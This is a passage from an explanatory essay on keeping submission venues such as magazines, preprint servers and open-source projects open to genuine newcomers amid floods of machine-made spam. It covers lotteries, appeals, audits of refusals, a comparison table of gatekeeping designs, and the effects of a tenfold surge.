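A lottery alone does little for newcomers when most submissions are machine-made. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 submissions and established members send 1,000. If reviewers read members' submissions first, they read none from newcomers. If the venue instead reserves 200 places for a lottery, and 400 genuine newcomers and 9,000 machine-made submissions enter it, each entry has about a 2% chance and reviewers read only eight or nine from genuine newcomers. Adding the check from the earlier queue example, which stops 95% of the machine-made submissions and 15% of the genuine ones, leaves 790 entries for the 200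 places. A genuine newcomer's overall chance of being read rises to about 22%, and reviewers read about 86 genuine newcomers' submissions.

Established members give up 200 of their places for this. Spammers can open more accounts to get more tickets, and a venue may need some form of personhood credential to prevent that. A newcomer who loses the draw can try again next time, and the loss does not count against her.

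The draw also lets the venue estimate the base rate of spam among newcomers who pass the check, which it usually doesn't know. The submissions drawn are a random sample of what those newcomers send, so the venue can use the share that is spam as its estimate.

### Appeals and checks on refusals

Appeals correct mistakes only when authors complain, and few authors complained when maintainers flagged their pull requests as slop. Appeals also favour people who argue well in English. They are still worth having, particularly if the venue explains its decision and a person who did not make the first decision reads the appeal.

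A venue has to look at refusals that nobody contested to find out how often it is wrong. It can draw a random sample of them, mix in some accepted submissions, hide the original decisions, and ask an experienced reader to judge each submission carefully.

Suppose a venue refuses 5,000 submissions in a year and rereads 200 of them. If 12 turn out to be honest, about 6% of its refusals, or 300 a year, are wrong. With a sample this small, the true number could be from about 170 to 510. Rereading the 200 submissions at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

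If the venue also accepted 2,700 honest submissions, then it refused 300 of 3,000 honest ones, and its false positive rate is 10%, not 6%. A venue that looked only at the 6% would underestimate how often its check refuses honest submissions.

The second reader can be wrong too, as the admissions officers were when they tried to recognise AI essays. Some cases will need evidence from the author, such as drafts or a short conversation. A venue can also test its moderators by submitting texts known to be written by people and counting how many they refuse. Neither method counts the people who never submitted.

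### The four newcomers compared

The table shows how the main designs affect the independent researcher, the writer who used AI to correct his English, the blind woman and the student without a card or passport. It assumes that all four can open an account. If the sign-up page uses a picture puzzle or a network block, the blind woman is shut out under every design.

| Design and status | Who gets in | Who still fails | Cost to the venue | Spammer's likely response |
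|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queue (Clarkesworld, in use) | The researcher, the blind woman and the student, some of them late | The writer, because the magazine forbids AI help | Somebody reads every suspicious item | Changes style until the filter misses it |
| Shared screeners (bioRxiv, in use; proposed for arXiv) | All four, if their work suits the venue | Anyone whose work looks formulaic at a glance | Staff and volunteers look at every submission | Sends fluent work that survives a quick read |
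| Trial allowance (HackerOne, in use) | All four, if an early attempt is good | Learners who need many attempts | A few readings per account | Opens many accounts |
| Minimum score with a second contact (Node.js, in use) | Anyone who finds the contact and gets a reply | People who give up at the main form | Volunteers answer private messages | Messages the volunteers too |
| Discussion first (several projects, in use) | The researcher, the blind woman and the student | The writer, where the project forbids AI-corrected messages | Maintainers answer short proposals | Has an AI agent write proposals |
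| Vouching on request (Vouch, experimental) | Anyone whose introduction convinces a maintainer | Anyone who gets no answer | Maintainers read introductions and keep lists | Targets the most lenient project |
| SocArXiv's rules (in use) | The researcher, the student with original work, and the writer if he discloses his AI use | People who need a pseudonym | Moderators read every paper and hear appeals | Follows the published rules to the letter |
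| Refundable deposit (mostly theory) | The researcher and the writer, and the blind woman if the payment page works with her screen reader | The student | Payments, refunds and disputes | Pays where the expected gain is larger |
| Reserved places by lottery (proposed) | Any of the four, with luck | Most newcomers during a flood | A fixed share of reading time | Opens accounts to get more tickets |

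For most venues, the best starting point is probably a brief human review of each newcomer's first submission, combined with a trial limit on how much each new account can send. Neither requires money, documents or contacts. The main weakness is that a spammer can open many accounts. A passport check could prevent this, but it would shut out newcomers without passports. A venue could instead let people choose among several kinds of evidence, such as a credential, a deposit or a recommendation from a maintainer.

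### What happens at ten times the volume

Almost all of these designs keep a place for newcomers by having a person read something. The amount to read grows with the volume of spam, but the number of readers usually does not.

Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 genuine stories and 1,000 machine-made ones a month. Its filter sends 90% of the machine-made stories and 5% of the genuine ones to a separate queue. The editor needs about 32 hours to go through these 950 stories at two minutes each. The 50 genuine writers wait a little longer, but the editor reads all their stories.

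If the machine-made stories increase tenfold, the separate queue grows to 9,050 stories a month, which would take about 300 hours to read. An editor with 40 hours can read 1,200. The other 7,850 pile up every month, so a design that was meant only to delay the 50 genuine writers now rejects most of them without telling them, even though the filter is as accurate as before. In the main queue, 1,000 machine-made stories get through instead of 100, so the first readers have nearly twice as much to read.

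The few genuine stories also become harder to notice. At first, one in 19 suspicious stories is genuine, but at the higher volume only one in 181 is. An editor who has read 100 bad stories in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be bad too. Clarke's readiness to reject doubtful stories as their number grew may be an early sign of this. Node.js closed its trial route to strangers at a volume of only about one report a day.

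Wrong refusals also become harder to find. If the 300 wrong refusals in the earlier example were among 47,300 refusals instead of 5,000, a sample of 200 would contain about one of them. The venue would have to reread nearly 1,900 refused submissions to find a dozen, when its readers were busiest.

A per-person limit holds up better than a reading rule if the same spammers send more, but not if there are ten times as many accounts. The work of running a lottery stays fixed as submissions grow, though each newcomer's chance shrinks. A venue can prepare for a surge by deciding in advance which stricter check to add, at what volume, and when to remove it. Node.js introduced its minimum score after one bad month, and neither its announcement nor its reporting page includes an end date.
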